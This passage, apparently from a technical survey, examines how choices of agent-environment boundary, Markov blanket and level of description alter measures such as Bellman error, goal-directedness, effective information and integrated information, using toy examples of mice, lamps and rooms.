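In the corridor examples, the mouse was a single unit and everything else was outside it. Other systems have no such obvious boundary. A program that plays video games often shrinks each screen image before choosing a move, and we can count this step as part of the program or as part of the game. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, shows that where we draw the boundary changes several basic quantities of reinforcement learning, even though the program plays the same way.

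### Inside or outside the agent

Jiang's smallest example has two equally likely situations, A and B. The only available action earns 1 in A and 0 in B. The learning program predicts a reward of 0.5 in both, because it can't tell them apart. If A and B count as different states of the environment, the prediction is wrong by 0.5 each time. If the step that makes them look alike belongs to the environment, there is only one state, the action earns 0.5 on average, and the prediction is right.

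The Bellman error changes here. It is the gap between the predicted value of an action and the expected reward plus the discounted predicted value of what comes next. (In this example, nothing comes next.) Its mean square is 0.25 with two states and 0 with one. The program receives the same even mix of ones and zeros in both cases, so it can't tell from its data which figure is right. Jiang uses this to explain Sutton and Barto's earlier finding that the Bellman error of a single prediction function can't be determined even from unlimited data.

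The boundary also affects theorems about how well a program will do. A typical one guarantees that the learned policy earns at least

v* − 2√(C(ε + ε_approx))

where v* is the best possible return, C measures how thoroughly the data cover the actions, ε is the error from limited data, and ε_approx is the mean squared error of the best available prediction. Here C is 1, and with unlimited data ε is 0. The guarantee is then 0.5 with one state and 0.5 − 2√0.25 = −0.5 with two, although the program actually earns 0.5 on average under both descriptions. Jiang proves another guarantee that uses only averages over the data, and it gives 0.5 wherever the boundary lies. As with the naive score that changed when the utilities doubled, the fault was in the formula.

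The optimal policy depends on the boundary too. Suppose the cheese is on the right 60% of the time, and a nearly blind mouse always goes right. If its eyes are part of the mouse, the cheese's location is available to it, and the optimal policy is to go to the cheese every time. If its eyes are part of the environment, the mouse receives no information, and always going right is optimal. The mouse that always goes right gets the cheese 60% of the time in both cases because, as Jiang points out, the expected return of a fixed policy doesn't change with the boundary.

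MEG changes with where the boundary is drawn. With the eyes inside the mouse, the mouse in the best-fitting model goes to the cheese with probability 0.6, and the score is only 0.02. With the eyes outside, always going right is the only optimal policy, so the score is the maximum of 0.69. The mouse's poor eyesight counts as a failure to pursue the cheese when the eyes are inside, and as a condition the mouse has to cope with when they are outside. A researcher studying how the mouse decides would have reason to put the eyes outside, and one studying how well the whole animal finds food would have reason to put them inside.

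This can be a problem when one agent learns from another. In a version of Jiang's example, a task ends in room A or room B, and the mouse must press the lever that matches the room. The mouse's earlier actions set the probability of ending in room A, which is at least one half. An expert that can tell the rooms apart always succeeds, so it has no reason to make room A more likely. A learner that can't tell them apart should make room A as likely as possible and then press lever A, but it can't learn this by watching the expert.

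The modeller can also treat every random event as already settled and part of the environment's state. The environment is then deterministic, and the optimal agent knows the result of every coin toss in advance, so almost any real agent would look incompetent by comparison. Gupta, in *The Agent-Environment Boundary*, suggests that the boundary between actions and observations may even shift as the agent gains control and understanding of its environment.

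### Markov blankets in a small graph

Other researchers try to derive the boundary from the system's statistics. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that makes the inside of a system statistically independent of the outside once we know their values, and researchers usually look for the smallest such set. In a causal graph without loops, a variable's blanket contains its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. The other causes are included because they are alternative explanations for the same effects. If a mouse ends up on the left of an icy corridor, it either chose left or slipped, so learning about the ice also tells us something about its choice.

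Suppose a mouse finds cheese by smell, which is sometimes misleading. The cheese's location affects the smell, and the smell affects the mouse's move. The move and the ice determine the mouse's position, and its position and the cheese's location determine whether it eats. With the move as the inside, the blanket depends on which variables the modeller includes:

| Variables in the model | Blanket | Outside |
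|---|---|---|
| All six | Smell, position, ice | Cheese's location, eating |
| Smell left out | Cheese's location, position, ice | Eating |
| Position left out | Smell, ice, cheese's location, eating | Nothing |
| Ice and cheese's location merged into "conditions" | Smell, position, conditions | Eating |

The mouse and the corridor are the same in all four rows. Leaving out the smell moves the cheese's location from the outside to the boundary, because the location is then a direct cause of the move. Leaving out the position makes eating a direct effect of the move, which puts everything else that affects eating on the boundary. Merging the ice with the cheese's location puts both on the boundary, although only the ice was there before.

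### Finding a blanket in a simulated soup

In *Life as we know it*, Friston (2013) uses Markov blankets to explain how living things might arise from ordinary physics. He argues that any system that has a Markov blanket, and whose long-run averages settle down, will appear to preserve itself and to infer what is happening outside it. This argument is part of his free energy principle, which describes persisting systems as if they were minimising surprise.

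To illustrate the argument, he simulates a soup of 128 particles, each with a position and a changing chemical state. Particles affect each other when they are less than one unit of distance apart. He finds a blanket as follows:

1. He records which particles affected which at least once during the last 256 seconds of a 2,048-second run.
2. From this record, he calculates how strongly each particle belongs to the most interconnected cluster.
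3. He counts the eight particles with the highest values as the inside.
4. He takes the blanket to be the particles that affect these eight, those that these eight affect, and any others that affect the same particles as the eight do.

This leaves 82 particles outside, so the blanket contains 38. He calls blanket particles sensory if the outside affects them and active if it doesn't.

The interaction distance is part of the soup's physics, at least in the simulation, but Friston chose the number eight, the 256-second window and the rule that one contact is enough. A row of nine particles, each in range only of its immediate neighbours, shows how such choices can change the boundary. If only the middle particle, number 5, is inside, the blanket is particles 3, 4, 6 and 7, and the other four are outside. If the middle three are inside, the blanket is particles 2, 3, 7 and 8, and only the two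 end particles are outside. If the middle five are inside, nothing is outside. If particle 9 drifts within range of particle 5 and then returns to its place, particles 8 and 9 join the blanket of particle 5, but only when the window includes the moment of contact.

Friston also tested whether the soup's structure depended on the boundary by preventing the internal, sensory or active particles from affecting their neighbours' chemical states. In each case the structure broke up within 512 seconds, while an undisturbed one kept its shape. This is good evidence that the particles form a cluster that holds itself together, but weaker evidence for exactly where its edge lies, since disabling a core of six or twelve particles might have had a similar effect.

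He accepts that a system can have many blankets. An animal's blanket encloses those of its organs, which enclose those of their cells. He conjectures that living things have blankets with especially low entropy, meaning that the boundary's states vary little. He doesn't think low entropy is enough, though, because a petrified stone has it too. He also denies that a candle flame has a blanket, because gas molecules leave its surface too quickly for any pattern of interactions to last.

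### Is the blanket in the model or in the world?

Some later work treats blankets as real features of organisms. *Multiscale integration* says that blankets provide a principled account of what belongs to a system, and that a cell's blanket is its outer membrane. *On Markov blankets and hierarchical self-organisation* describes blankets as necessary for life. In *The Markov blankets of life*, Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018) argue that every living system has a blanket, and that smaller blankets can assemble into a larger one.

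In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022), Bruineberg and colleagues object to treating a feature of a model as a feature of the world. For example, the smelling mouse's blanket moves when a researcher stops measuring the smell, even though its skin doesn't. A blanket can coincide with a physical boundary like a cell membrane, but only if the modeller includes suitable variables, and choosing them may require already knowing where the membrane is.

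Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, defend the theory but accept part of this criticism. In their view, a blanket shows only that one could divide a system in a certain way. They also discuss a more technical objection, that the conditions that guarantee a separation between inside and outside seem too restrictive for a theory that is supposed to apply to almost everything. They count Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, among those who raise it.

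Even if a system's outside can affect its inside only through its boundary, the system may have no Markov blanket at any single moment. Suppose the weather is warm for two days or cold for two days, with equal probability. A thermometer on the wall of a house is right 80% of the time, independently each day, and a notebook inside contains yesterday's reading. The weather can affect the notebook only through the thermometer. If today's reading is "warm", there is an 80% chance that the weather is warm. This rises to 94% if the notebook also says "warm", and falls to 50% if it says "cold". The notebook is therefore independent of the weather only given the readings from both days, since it just repeats yesterday's.

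Defenders of the theory responded by defining blankets over whole histories instead of single moments. This solves the problem in the thermometer example, but the modeller must now decide how much history to include. Defining blankets this way also makes them easier to find. Beck and Ramstead note that in a row of elements that affect only their neighbours, every element has a blanket at every moment, whatever the elements are doing. For example, any segment of a fuse would count as an object, whether or not it was burning.

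They therefore prefer the blankets that give the simplest description of how the whole system changes. Their algorithm labels each small part of a system as object, boundary or environment. The labels can change over time, but not directly from environment to object. They run the algorithm at least ten times and keep the result with the best score, which rewards fitting the data and penalises complexity.

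When applied to a simulated burning fuse, the algorithm usually labels the burning region as the object, with one boundary in front and another behind. The labels move along the fuse with the flame, and the object disappears when the flame goes out. This contradicts Friston's conclusion about flames. Some runs label the burnt part of the fuse as the object instead, but they score worse.

The other main example is Newton's cradle, a row of five hanging balls in which a swinging ball at one end knocks out a ball at the other. An older method with fixed blankets finds one object centred on the middle ball, however many balls are swinging. The new algorithm has two common solutions. In one, the moving balls are the object, the stationary balls are the environment, and a ball belongs to the boundary only during a collision. In the other, the stationary balls are the boundary, the moving balls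 on one side are the object, and those on the other side are the environment.

Beck and Ramstead say their approach removes the need for the user to draw arbitrary boundaries, but the modeller still chooses the possible number of objects, the number of variables for each object and the form of the laws connecting them. In a simulation of a cell-like cluster, they allowed for eleven objects and the algorithm found five. Two of these were the same membrane before and after it developed rotating, tail-like structures.

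Beck and Ramstead answer the objection that Markov blankets can't describe flames, but they don't answer Bruineberg and colleagues. They deny that their labels have metaphysical significance, and defend them as useful for prediction and for describing data compactly. They also warn that this version of the algorithm isn't reliable for prediction, partly because it treats every nonlinear effect as noise.

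### Different kinds of individual

Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020), in *The information theory of individuality*, begin with persistence instead of separation. They define an individual as a collection of parts that carries information from its past into its future, and they allow individuality to come in degrees. Their measures use mutual information, I(X; Y), which is the number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. If S and E are the present states of the system and its environment, and S′ is the system's next state, the three main measures are:

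- Organismal individuality, I(S′; S), is how much the system's present state tells us about its next state.
- Colonial individuality, I(S′; S | E), is how much the system's present state tells us if we already know the state of the environment.
- Environmental determination, I(S′; E | S), is how much the environment's state tells us if we already know the system's present state.

A lamp controlled by a signal of 0 or 1 shows how they differ. In each row of this table, the lamp is equally likely to be on or off, and the scores are in bits.

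| Lamp's rule | Signal | Organismal | Colonial | Environmental |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never changes | Random at each step | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| On after a 1, off after a 0 | Random at each step | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| On after a 1, off after a 0 | Always 1 or always 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Switches after a 1, stays as it is after a 0 | Random at each step | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The lamp follows the same rule in the two middle rows, but its organismal score rises from 0 to 1 when the signal stops changing. The lamp's state then predicts its future because it contains a copy of a constant signal. Krakauer and colleagues found a similar pattern in their two-part example. When the environment had memory and strongly influenced the system, organismal individuality was high and the other two measures were low.

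The modeller must also decide which parts belong to the system. *A coarse-graining account of individuality* notes that there are 2ⁿ − 2 ways to divide n variables into a system and an environment, which is 30 for five variables and about 3 × 10³⁸ for 128. The modeller can't choose a division using the organismal and colonial scores alone, because neither score ever falls when more of the environment is included in the system. Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge that a precise boundary would require a penalty for size.

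The boundary then depends on the size of the penalty. Suppose two lamps exchange states at each step, so that together they carry 2 bits into the future. A third lamp keeps its state 90% of the time and carries 0.53 bits. With a penalty of 0.5 bits per lamp, the best system contains all three lamps, scoring 1.03 bits against 1 for the pair. With a penalty of 0.6 bits, the pair is best, scoring 0.8 against 0.73. With a penalty above 1 bit, every system has a negative score.

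*Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* places the boundary where adding anything else would make the system worse at predicting itself. The organismal score never falls as more is added, so it can't peak at such a boundary. The peak must come from some further choice in how one measures prediction, or from the limits of the data.

An agent's measured boundary also depends on the time window. *Community First Theory* applies related measures to groups of *Tetrahymena*, a single-celled organism. Soon after the cells divided, 97% were strongly coupled to the others. In the middle phase, 27% had futures that depended almost entirely on their own states. Coupling partly returned before the next division. The cells themselves may have changed, but a researcher who used one window for the whole period could miss the change.

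Some of these results are compatible. The lamp that switches after a 1 has an organismal score of 0 because its present state alone doesn't predict its next state, and a colonial score of 1 because its present state does predict the next one once we know the signal. Both statements are true, and Krakauer and colleagues describe their measures as different "windows" on individuality. The scores would conflict only if someone took each one to settle whether the lamp is an individual, without saying in what sense.

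The two solutions for Newton's cradle are closer to a real disagreement, because they come from the same definition and data, but one treats the stationary balls as the environment and the other treats them as the boundary. The algorithm can compare the scores of these two solutions, but comparing scores can't settle whether a flame has a Markov blanket. Friston tracked the gas molecules, which leave almost at once, while Beck and Ramstead tracked the burning region, which lasts until the fuse runs out.

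## What happens when the system is described more coarsely?

Friston's gas molecules and Beck and Ramstead's burning region belong to the same flame, described at two levels of detail. A modeller has to choose a level even when the boundary is settled. The corridor mouse's run to the cheese can count as one move or as a series of steps, and the model can include or ignore which paw the mouse leads with. These choices may change the mouse's score even though its behaviour stays the same.

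### Splitting the mouse's moves

MacDermott and colleagues warn that MEG may change if the modeller records a decision with many fine-grained options instead of two. They don't work out an example, but we can calculate several from their formula.

Suppose the modeller also records which front paw the mouse leads with, so that each of the two moves becomes two. As with the slow and fast moves earlier, a mouse that always goes to the cheese still scores 0.69, because the goal still predicts its move twice as well as a uniform guess does. But if the mouse always leads with its left paw, and the utility function may depend on the paw as well as the cheese, one such function predicts every move with certainty and the score rises to ln 4 = 1.39. The higher score reflects a real regularity in the mouse's behaviour that the description with two moves left out.

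The effect is different if the modeller splits only one of the moves. Suppose the mouse can go right along the near wall, down the middle or along the far wall, but "left" remains a single move. When the cheese is on the left, the cheese goal predicts the move with certainty, beating the uniform guess by ln 4 = 1.39. When the cheese is on the right, the goal gives each of the three routes probability ⅓, beating the uniform guess by only ln(4/3) = 0.29. The average is 0.84. The score rises because the uniform guess now assigns a 75% probability to going right, not because the finer description reveals anything new about the mouse's pursuit of cheese. With a hundred routes to the right, the score would be 2.31.

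The choice of moves can also create an apparent preference. A mouse that chooses evenly among these four moves scores 0 for every goal, because the uniform guess describes it exactly. If the modeller records only "left" or "right", the same mouse goes right 75% of the time. With its final position as the target, it scores 0.75 ln 0.75 + 0.25 ln 0.25 + ln 2 = 0.13. A mouse that chooses left or right with equal probability scores 0 when there are two moves, but seems to favour the left when there are four.

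| Mouse | Target | Left or right | Left, or three routes right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | Cheese | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Chooses evenly among the four moves | Final position | 0.13 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin between left and right | Final position | 0 | 0.14 |

These results all depend on what a mouse without a goal would do. If three tunnels lead right and one leads left, a mouse that picks tunnels at random will go right 75% of the time, so the uniform guess over four moves is a sensible baseline. If the three routes are paths across an open floor, a coin toss between left and right may be more realistic. The modeller could also watch the mouse when there is no cheese and use those frequencies as the baseline. Suppose it then goes left half the time and divides the other half evenly among the routes to the right. If both the guess and the model of the goal use this baseline,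 the cheese-seeker scores 0.69 however many routes lead right. The score no longer depends on how the modeller divides the moves, but it still depends on which behaviour the modeller accepts as having no goal.

Dividing each score by its maximum doesn't solve the problem. The cheese-seeker gets 100% of the maximum with two moves, 50% when the modeller records the paw, and 60% when the modeller splits the move to the right into three routes, even though this split raises the score itself.

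Merging time steps has a similar effect. Suppose the cheese is ten steps away and disappears after ten steps. The cheese-seeker scores 0.69 if the modeller records a single choice of direction, and 6.93 if the modeller records a choice at every step. The higher score is reasonable if a mouse without a goal would pick a new direction at each step, since it would get the cheese only once in 1,024 trials. But if it would keep going in its first direction, it would get the cheese half the time, and 0.69 is the better figure.

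### Effective information

MEG scores a system at whatever level of description the modeller provides. The theory of causal emergence, which Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi introduced in *Quantifying causal emergence shows that macro can beat micro* (2013), offers a way to choose the level. According to the theory, a coarse description can have stronger causal relationships than the detailed one it summarises.

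*Quantifying emergent complexity* (Hoel, 2026) uses a thermostat that reads 20°C as an example. Someone who knew the state of every particle in the room could predict the reading. But that exact arrangement of particles wasn't necessary, because many others would have produced the same reading. The room's temperature was necessary, so Hoel considers it the better answer to what caused the reading.

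The 2013 theory measures the strength of these relationships by effective information. An experimenter puts the system in each of its n states equally often and records which state comes next. Effective information is the mutual information between the starting state and the next one:

EI = H(next state) − (1/n) Σ_s H(next state | s)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is the uncertainty about the next state when the starting state is unknown, and the second is the average uncertainty that remains once the starting state is known.

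Suppose a mouse lives in a building with four rooms. Three are connected, and a mouse in one of them is equally likely to be in any of the three at the next step, including the one it is in now. The fourth is sealed, so a mouse there stays there. If the experimenter puts the mouse in each room equally often, it is also equally likely to be in each room at the next step, so the first term, the uncertainty about its next room, is 2 bits. The uncertainty that remains once the starting room is known is log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits for each connected room and 0 for the sealed room, or 1.19 bits on average. Effective information is therefore 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits.

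Now suppose the modeller merges the three connected rooms into one state. The mouse is either in the connected part or in the sealed room, and it always stays there, so the starting state predicts the next one perfectly. Since the experimenter starts the mouse in each state equally often, effective information is 1 bit. The coarser description has more effective information, so by the 2013 theory this is a case of causal emergence.

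Merging states can raise or lower effective information, depending on how they are merged. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2024) describes a network of four on/off variables that has 1.15 bits of effective information in full detail. Grouping the variables into two pairs, and treating each pair as a single on/off variable, raises this to 1.55 bits. With the same pairs but a different rule for when a pair counts as on, effective information falls to 0.18 bits.

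### Where the extra information comes from

In the building, the two levels correspond to different experiments. With four rooms, the experimenter puts the mouse in the sealed room a quarter of the time. With two states, the experimenter puts it there half the time. If we keep the original frequencies and give the merged state weight ¾ and the sealed room weight ¼, effective information is

¾ log₂(4/3) + ¼ log₂ 4 = 0.81 bits

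This is the same as in the detailed description. If we keep the detailed description but put the mouse in the sealed room half the time and in each connected room one-sixth of the time, effective information is 1 bit without any merging. The gain comes entirely from changing the intervention distribution, which is how often the experimenter sets each state.

| Description | Equal weight on its states | Equal weight on the four rooms |
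|---|---|---|
| All four rooms | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| Two connected rooms merged | 0.92 bits | 0.81 bits |
| All three connected rooms merged | 1 bit | 0.81 bits |

This follows from a general rule of information theory. If the experiment stays the same, merging states can never increase the mutual information between the starting state and the next one. Hoel (2016) relates causal emergence to channel capacity, the most information a noisy channel can carry with the best mix of inputs. Equal weights on the merged states reach the building's capacity of 1 bit, but equal weights on the four rooms don't.

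Eberhardt and Lee (2022), in *Causal Emergence: When Distortions in a Map Obscure the Territory*, object that this distribution comes from the investigator and has nothing to do with the system. Calculating a channel's capacity shows which inputs a sender ought to use, but an inexperienced sender may use others. They argue that the theory similarly identifies potential causal emergence, and that whether a system actually exhibits it is a separate empirical question. In the building example, the answer depends on how often something other than the experimenter puts the mouse in the sealed room.

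They also object that the theory defines the effect of intervening on a merged state as the equally weighted average of the effects of its detailed states. Suppose a modeller merges two detailed states, one that leaves a caged animal alive and one that kills it. Intervening on the merged state would then leave the animal half-dead on average, although any real intervention would either kill it or not. This is the same fault as in the total cholesterol example.

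One might hope that maximising effective information would keep such different states apart, but it doesn't always. Suppose a mouse moves between rooms A and B, and a trap holds it permanently once it is caught:

| Now | Next in A | Next in B | Next in the trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room A | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Room B | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Trap | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Effective information is 0.73 bits for the detailed description and 0.76 bits when rooms A and B are merged. Under the theory, the coarser description is therefore better. In that description, a mouse outside the trap has a 10% risk of being caught at the next step, but the actual risk is zero in A and 20% in B. The average may be useful to someone who can't tell which room the mouse is in, but it would mislead someone deciding where to put the mouse.

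Eberhardt and Lee acknowledge that a ban on merging states with different effects could be too strict, because it would rule out some of Hoel's own examples. They suggest allowing small differences, and choosing the level of detail separately for causes and effects. For example, predicting exactly where a football will enter the goal requires a detailed description of the kick, but predicting whether it will go left or right may not.

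Eberhardt and Lee also object that the best level can depend on how often the investigator measures the system. In one system with three states, the theory merges two of them if the investigator looks one step ahead, but keeps all three separate if the investigator looks two steps ahead. They report that most systems have some inconsistency of this kind. Two researchers who studied the same system at different sampling rates could therefore disagree about whether it has a higher causal level.

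Aaronson had already criticised the theory in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)*. Hoel replied in *a primer on causal emergence* that the criticism seemed to reflect a misunderstanding, and he has since answered the objection to equal weights more fully.

### Hoel's replies

One reply is that causal emergence doesn't depend on effective information or on equal weights. Comolatti and Hoel (2025), in *Consilience in Causation*, examined more than a dozen measures of causation from philosophy, psychology, statistics and other fields. They also compared three ways to choose the intervention distribution, each with its own drawback:

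- The experimenter can use the frequencies with which the system visits its states in the long run. But a system that settles into one state and stays there would then have no causation at all.
- The experimenter can weight all states equally. But this can include absurd alternatives. If a plant dies because a friend forgot to water it, the Queen of England's failure to water it would count as just as much of a cause.
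- The experimenter can use only states close to the actual one. But someone must then decide how close is close enough.

They tested the measures on a system with 16 states in two groups of eight. The system always moves from one group to the other, but the state it reaches within that group may be random. They found instances of causal emergence with all the measures and all three kinds of distribution. They accept that assessing causation always involves some subjectivity, but conclude that subjectivity isn't the source of causal emergence.

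This is good evidence that the effect isn't specific to one formula. But Comolatti and Hoel designed the system so that its two groups would alternate perfectly no matter how noisy the details were. Their result shows that the measures can all detect emergence in a favourable case, but not that they would all give the same level in a less tidy one.

Hoel also revised the theory, first in a preprint, *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025), and then in *Quantifying emergent complexity*. The revised theory uses the sufficiency and necessity of causes. The sufficiency of a cause is the probability that its effect follows. Its necessity is one minus the probability that the effect would occur if something else had happened instead. Hoel averages each quantity over the whole system, adds the two averages and subtracts 1. The degree of causal emergence is the amount by which merging states raises this total.

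In the building with four rooms, average sufficiency is 0.50 and average necessity is 0.83, so the total is 0.33. When the modeller merges the connected rooms, both quantities are 1 and the total is 1. The total stays at 1 if we give the merged states weights of ¾ and ¼, so the gain no longer depends on changing the experiment, and Hoel's reply succeeds in this example.

The gain now has a different source. "The mouse will be in one of the connected rooms" is a less specific prediction than naming the room, and so it is easier to get right. (This doesn't guarantee a gain. If every room led to every other with equal probability, merging rooms in pairs would raise sufficiency and lower necessity by the same amount, and the total would stay at 0.)

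This is clearer in another version of the total that Hoel gives, effective information divided by its maximum, log₂ n. With equal weights at each level, this ratio rises from 0.81/2 = 0.41 to 1/1 = 1. If we keep the weights at ¾ and ¼, effective information stays at 0.81 bits, but the ratio still rises to 0.81 because the maximum falls from 2 bits to 1.

Hoel drops the factor log₂ n because he thinks it obscures how causation changes from one level to another. His example has eight states in two groups of four, and each state is equally likely to lead to any state in its own group. Effective information is 1 bit both before and after the modeller merges each group into a single state, because the groups are the same size and equal weights on the groups are therefore the same as equal weights on the states. Hoel says that the original theory therefore finds no emergence, whereas the revised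 total rises from ⅓ to 1. However, *Flickering Emergences* describes the original theory as comparing effective information after dividing it by its maximum. By that criterion, the original theory would have found emergence here too.

Which formula is better depends on what the description is for. If a keeper only wants to know whether the mouse has got into the sealed room, merging the other three rooms discards nothing the keeper needs and gives a perfectly reliable rule, but a keeper who has to find the mouse still needs to know how it moves among those three.

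Hoel still recommends equal weights at each level, although the revised theory doesn't require them. He argues that if the detailed level determined the weights, measuring how strongly a light switch controls a bulb would require accounting for all the atoms in both. This is a good reason not to give a state more weight just because it can be realised in more ways at the detailed level, but it doesn't justify equal weights when the purpose is to learn how the system behaves in its normal surroundings, where some states may be much more common than others.

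Hoel's revision also addresses Eberhardt and Lee's objection that the original theory selected only one level above the most detailed, whereas scientists study many systems at several. Hoel now goes from the detailed description to a coarser one in steps and measures the gain from each step. In the building, merging two connected rooms raises the second version of the total from 0.41 to 0.58, and merging the third with them raises it to 1. Hoel uses the term "emergent complexity" for how widely these gains are spread across the steps. It is highest when every step adds the same amount and zero when a single step produces the whole gain.

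The modeller also has to choose the path. Hoel suggests taking the longest path to the description with the largest total gain, while discarding coarse descriptions that are inconsistent with the detailed one. He acknowledges that the theory can't yet combine different paths, and that checking every description quickly becomes impractical as the number of states grows. There are 15 ways to group four states and 115,975 ways to group ten.

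### Taking the maximum over every level

Integrated information theory, which aims to explain consciousness, also requires a choice of level of description. Its measure, Φ, is roughly the information that a system's present state contains about its past and future beyond what its parts contain separately. In the theory, Φ is a property of the system itself, like mass or charge, so its value can't depend on how an observer describes the system.

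*The Phi measure of integrated information is not well-defined* (Barrett and Mediano, 2019) explains how integrated information theory is meant to avoid this dependence. Under the theory, the correct level of description is the one with the highest Φ across every way to divide the system into components, every length of time step and every set of states the components could have. According to *Integrated information theory* (Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues, 2026), a similar rule sets boundaries. Of all the overlapping regions that might be conscious, only the one with the most integrated information is conscious.

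If every level had a definite value and one of them were the highest, this rule would remove the modeller's choice of level. Nobody can search every level of a real physical system for the maximum, but Barrett and Mediano accept that this alone doesn't refute the theory, since a system could have a maximum that no observer can calculate. Their main objection is that Φ isn't well defined, and they give three reasons.

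The version of the theory that Barrett and Mediano examine needs a measure of distance between states, and there is no single correct one. If two states differ by 3 in one component and by 4 in another, the distance between them is 7 if we add the differences, 5 if we measure in a straight line, and 4 if we take only the larger difference. When each component has two possible states, the theory uses the number of components that differ, but Barrett and Mediano find no equally natural choice for components in general.

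The theory also has to give equal probability to every state, which is impossible for a quantity with no fixed limits, such as the voltage across a neuron's membrane. Barrett and Mediano explain that the theory can't use a different distribution because any other choice would depend on information the observer happens to have, and observed frequencies could change as soon as the recording stopped. But equal probabilities also depend on the description, as the example of the mouse with three routes to the right shows. The theory therefore needs the search over levels to determine which states should be equally probable.

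Finally, Φ requires the next state to depend only on the present one, and merging states can break this condition. Suppose a mouse repeatedly runs through three rooms in the same order, and only the third has a camera. A full description meets the condition, because the present room determines the next. But if we know only whether the camera sees the mouse, the first two rooms merge into a single "not seen" state. From that state, the probability that the camera sees the mouse at the next step depends on what happened one step ago. If the camera saw the mouse then, the mouse is now in the first room and the probability is 0. If it didn't, the mouse is in the second room and the probability is 1.

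Barrett and Mediano argue that a single level with memory is enough to leave Φ undefined, because Φ is the highest value over all levels. They consider including more and more past steps in the calculation. One extra step would be enough for the mouse with the camera, but the method doesn't work for every system. Their counterexample is a random walk in which we record only whether the walker is above some threshold. Whether the walker will still be above the threshold at the next step depends on how far above it is now. That distance has no upper limit, so the possible distances can't all be equally likely.

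Barrett and colleagues find that the current version of the theory, IIT 4.0, still has the problems with memory and continuous quantities. They say it gives no result for brains, whose activity has memory at the levels researchers typically model. So far, researchers have computed Φ only for toy systems of a few on/off units with no internal structure and no memory. In those systems, the most detailed level is given in advance.

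There may also be no level with the highest value. Barrett and colleagues say it is uncertain whether the theory's quantities stay within limits as the modeller divides states more finely, but effective information can grow without limit. If a wheel with n positions turns by exactly one position at each step, its effective information is log₂ n, which is 3.6 bits for 12 positions and 5.9 bits for 60. Choosing the level with the highest score would also fail for MEG, because the cheese-seeker's score rises without limit as the modeller adds routes to the right.

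Barrett and Mediano suggest basing the theory on continuous fields instead, in particular the brain's electromagnetic field. A formula for the information in a field would remove the need to compare different ways of dividing it into components and states. Barrett and colleagues are agnostic about whether a revised theory could be both mathematically well defined and compatible with fundamental physics.

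## Can one description be shown to be better than another?

Choosing the level with the highest score is unreliable, since some scores keep rising as the modeller adds detail. Several researchers instead compare the descriptions themselves, and accept a coarse one if it agrees with the detailed one about something that matters, such as the effects of an experiment or what the system will do next.

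### Causal consistency

An experimenter can get from a detailed intervention to a coarse result by two routes. One is to intervene in the detailed model and then coarse-grain the outcome. The other is to translate the intervention into coarse terms and apply it in the coarse model. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, call the coarse model an exact transformation of the detailed one if both routes give the same probabilities for every allowed intervention i:

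τ(P_detailed under do(i)) = P_coarse under do(ω(i))

Here τ turns detailed states into coarse ones, and ω turns detailed interventions into coarse ones. If an experimenter can add one intervention to another in the detailed model, the same must be possible in the coarse model.

Total cholesterol fails this test too. Suppose a person's risk of heart disease equals their level of LDL, the harmful kind, minus their level of HDL, the protective kind. Someone with 120 units of LDL and 50 of HDL has a total of 170 and a risk of 70. A diet that adds 20 units of LDL raises the total to 190 and the risk to 90. A diet that adds 20 units of HDL also raises the total to 190 but lowers the risk to 50. The coarse model can give only one risk for "set the total to 190", so it must be wrong about at least one diet.

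The failure depends on which interventions the modeller allows. If everyone had 50 units of HDL and no diet could change it, the total could reach 190 only through a change in LDL, and the coarse model would pass. Rubenstein and colleagues note that their own examples of exact transformations would also fail if they allowed more interventions.

One of those examples concerns averages. Suppose two heaters warm two rooms. Each unit of output from the first heater warms the rooms by 0.7 and 0.3 degrees, and each unit from the second by 0.4 and 0.6 degrees. Every unit adds one degree in total, so the average output is enough to predict the average warming. If the second heater lost half its heat through a window, the average output would no longer be enough, because the warming would also depend on which heater produced the output. The experimenter must also set both heaters, since setting only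 one does not determine the average output.

Another example replaces a process with the state it settles into. Suppose a room's temperature moves halfway to the heater's setting every hour. A coarse model can omit the hourly changes and set the final temperature equal to the heater's setting. This model correctly predicts the effect of holding the setting at 30 degrees permanently, but not of holding it there for a single hour. Kenton and colleagues rely on a similar simplification when they change a mechanism and wait for the mouse to finish learning.

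Rubenstein and colleagues offer no criterion for choosing among the exact transformations of a model, and they deny that any model is the "correct" one.

### Stricter versions of the test

The test can also accept unrelated models. Beckers and Halpern (2018) prove this in *Abstracting Causal Models*, using two arbitrary models that each have a single fixed state and allow no interventions. For example, one model could contain only a sleeping mouse and the other only a high tide. If a modeller mapped these two states to each other, each model would be an exact transformation of the other, because there would be no intervention that could give different results in the two models.

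They tighten the definition in several steps. The match must hold whatever the probabilities of the background conditions, and the way the modeller translates states must determine how they translate interventions. Every coarse state must also correspond to some detailed state. In a strong abstraction, every intervention on the coarse variables must have a detailed counterpart. In a constructive abstraction, each coarse variable must also summarise a separate cluster of detailed variables.

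Suppose the coarse variables for a square of four pixels, each black or white, are the number of black pixels in the top row and the number in the left column. If both top pixels are black, the left column has at least one black pixel, so nobody can set the top count to 2 and the left count to 0. The strong version therefore excludes this model, but it allows one that counts the black pixels in the top row and left column together. Beckers and Halpern make the same point with a larger grid.

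Beckers and Halpern also describe a falling object by its kinetic and potential energy instead of its mass, height and speed. Changing only the mass changes both energies by amounts that depend on the height and speed, so no intervention on the energies corresponds to it. The energy description still works if the experimenter always sets mass, height and speed together. It is therefore an abstraction but not a strong one, and they consider it sensible and useful.

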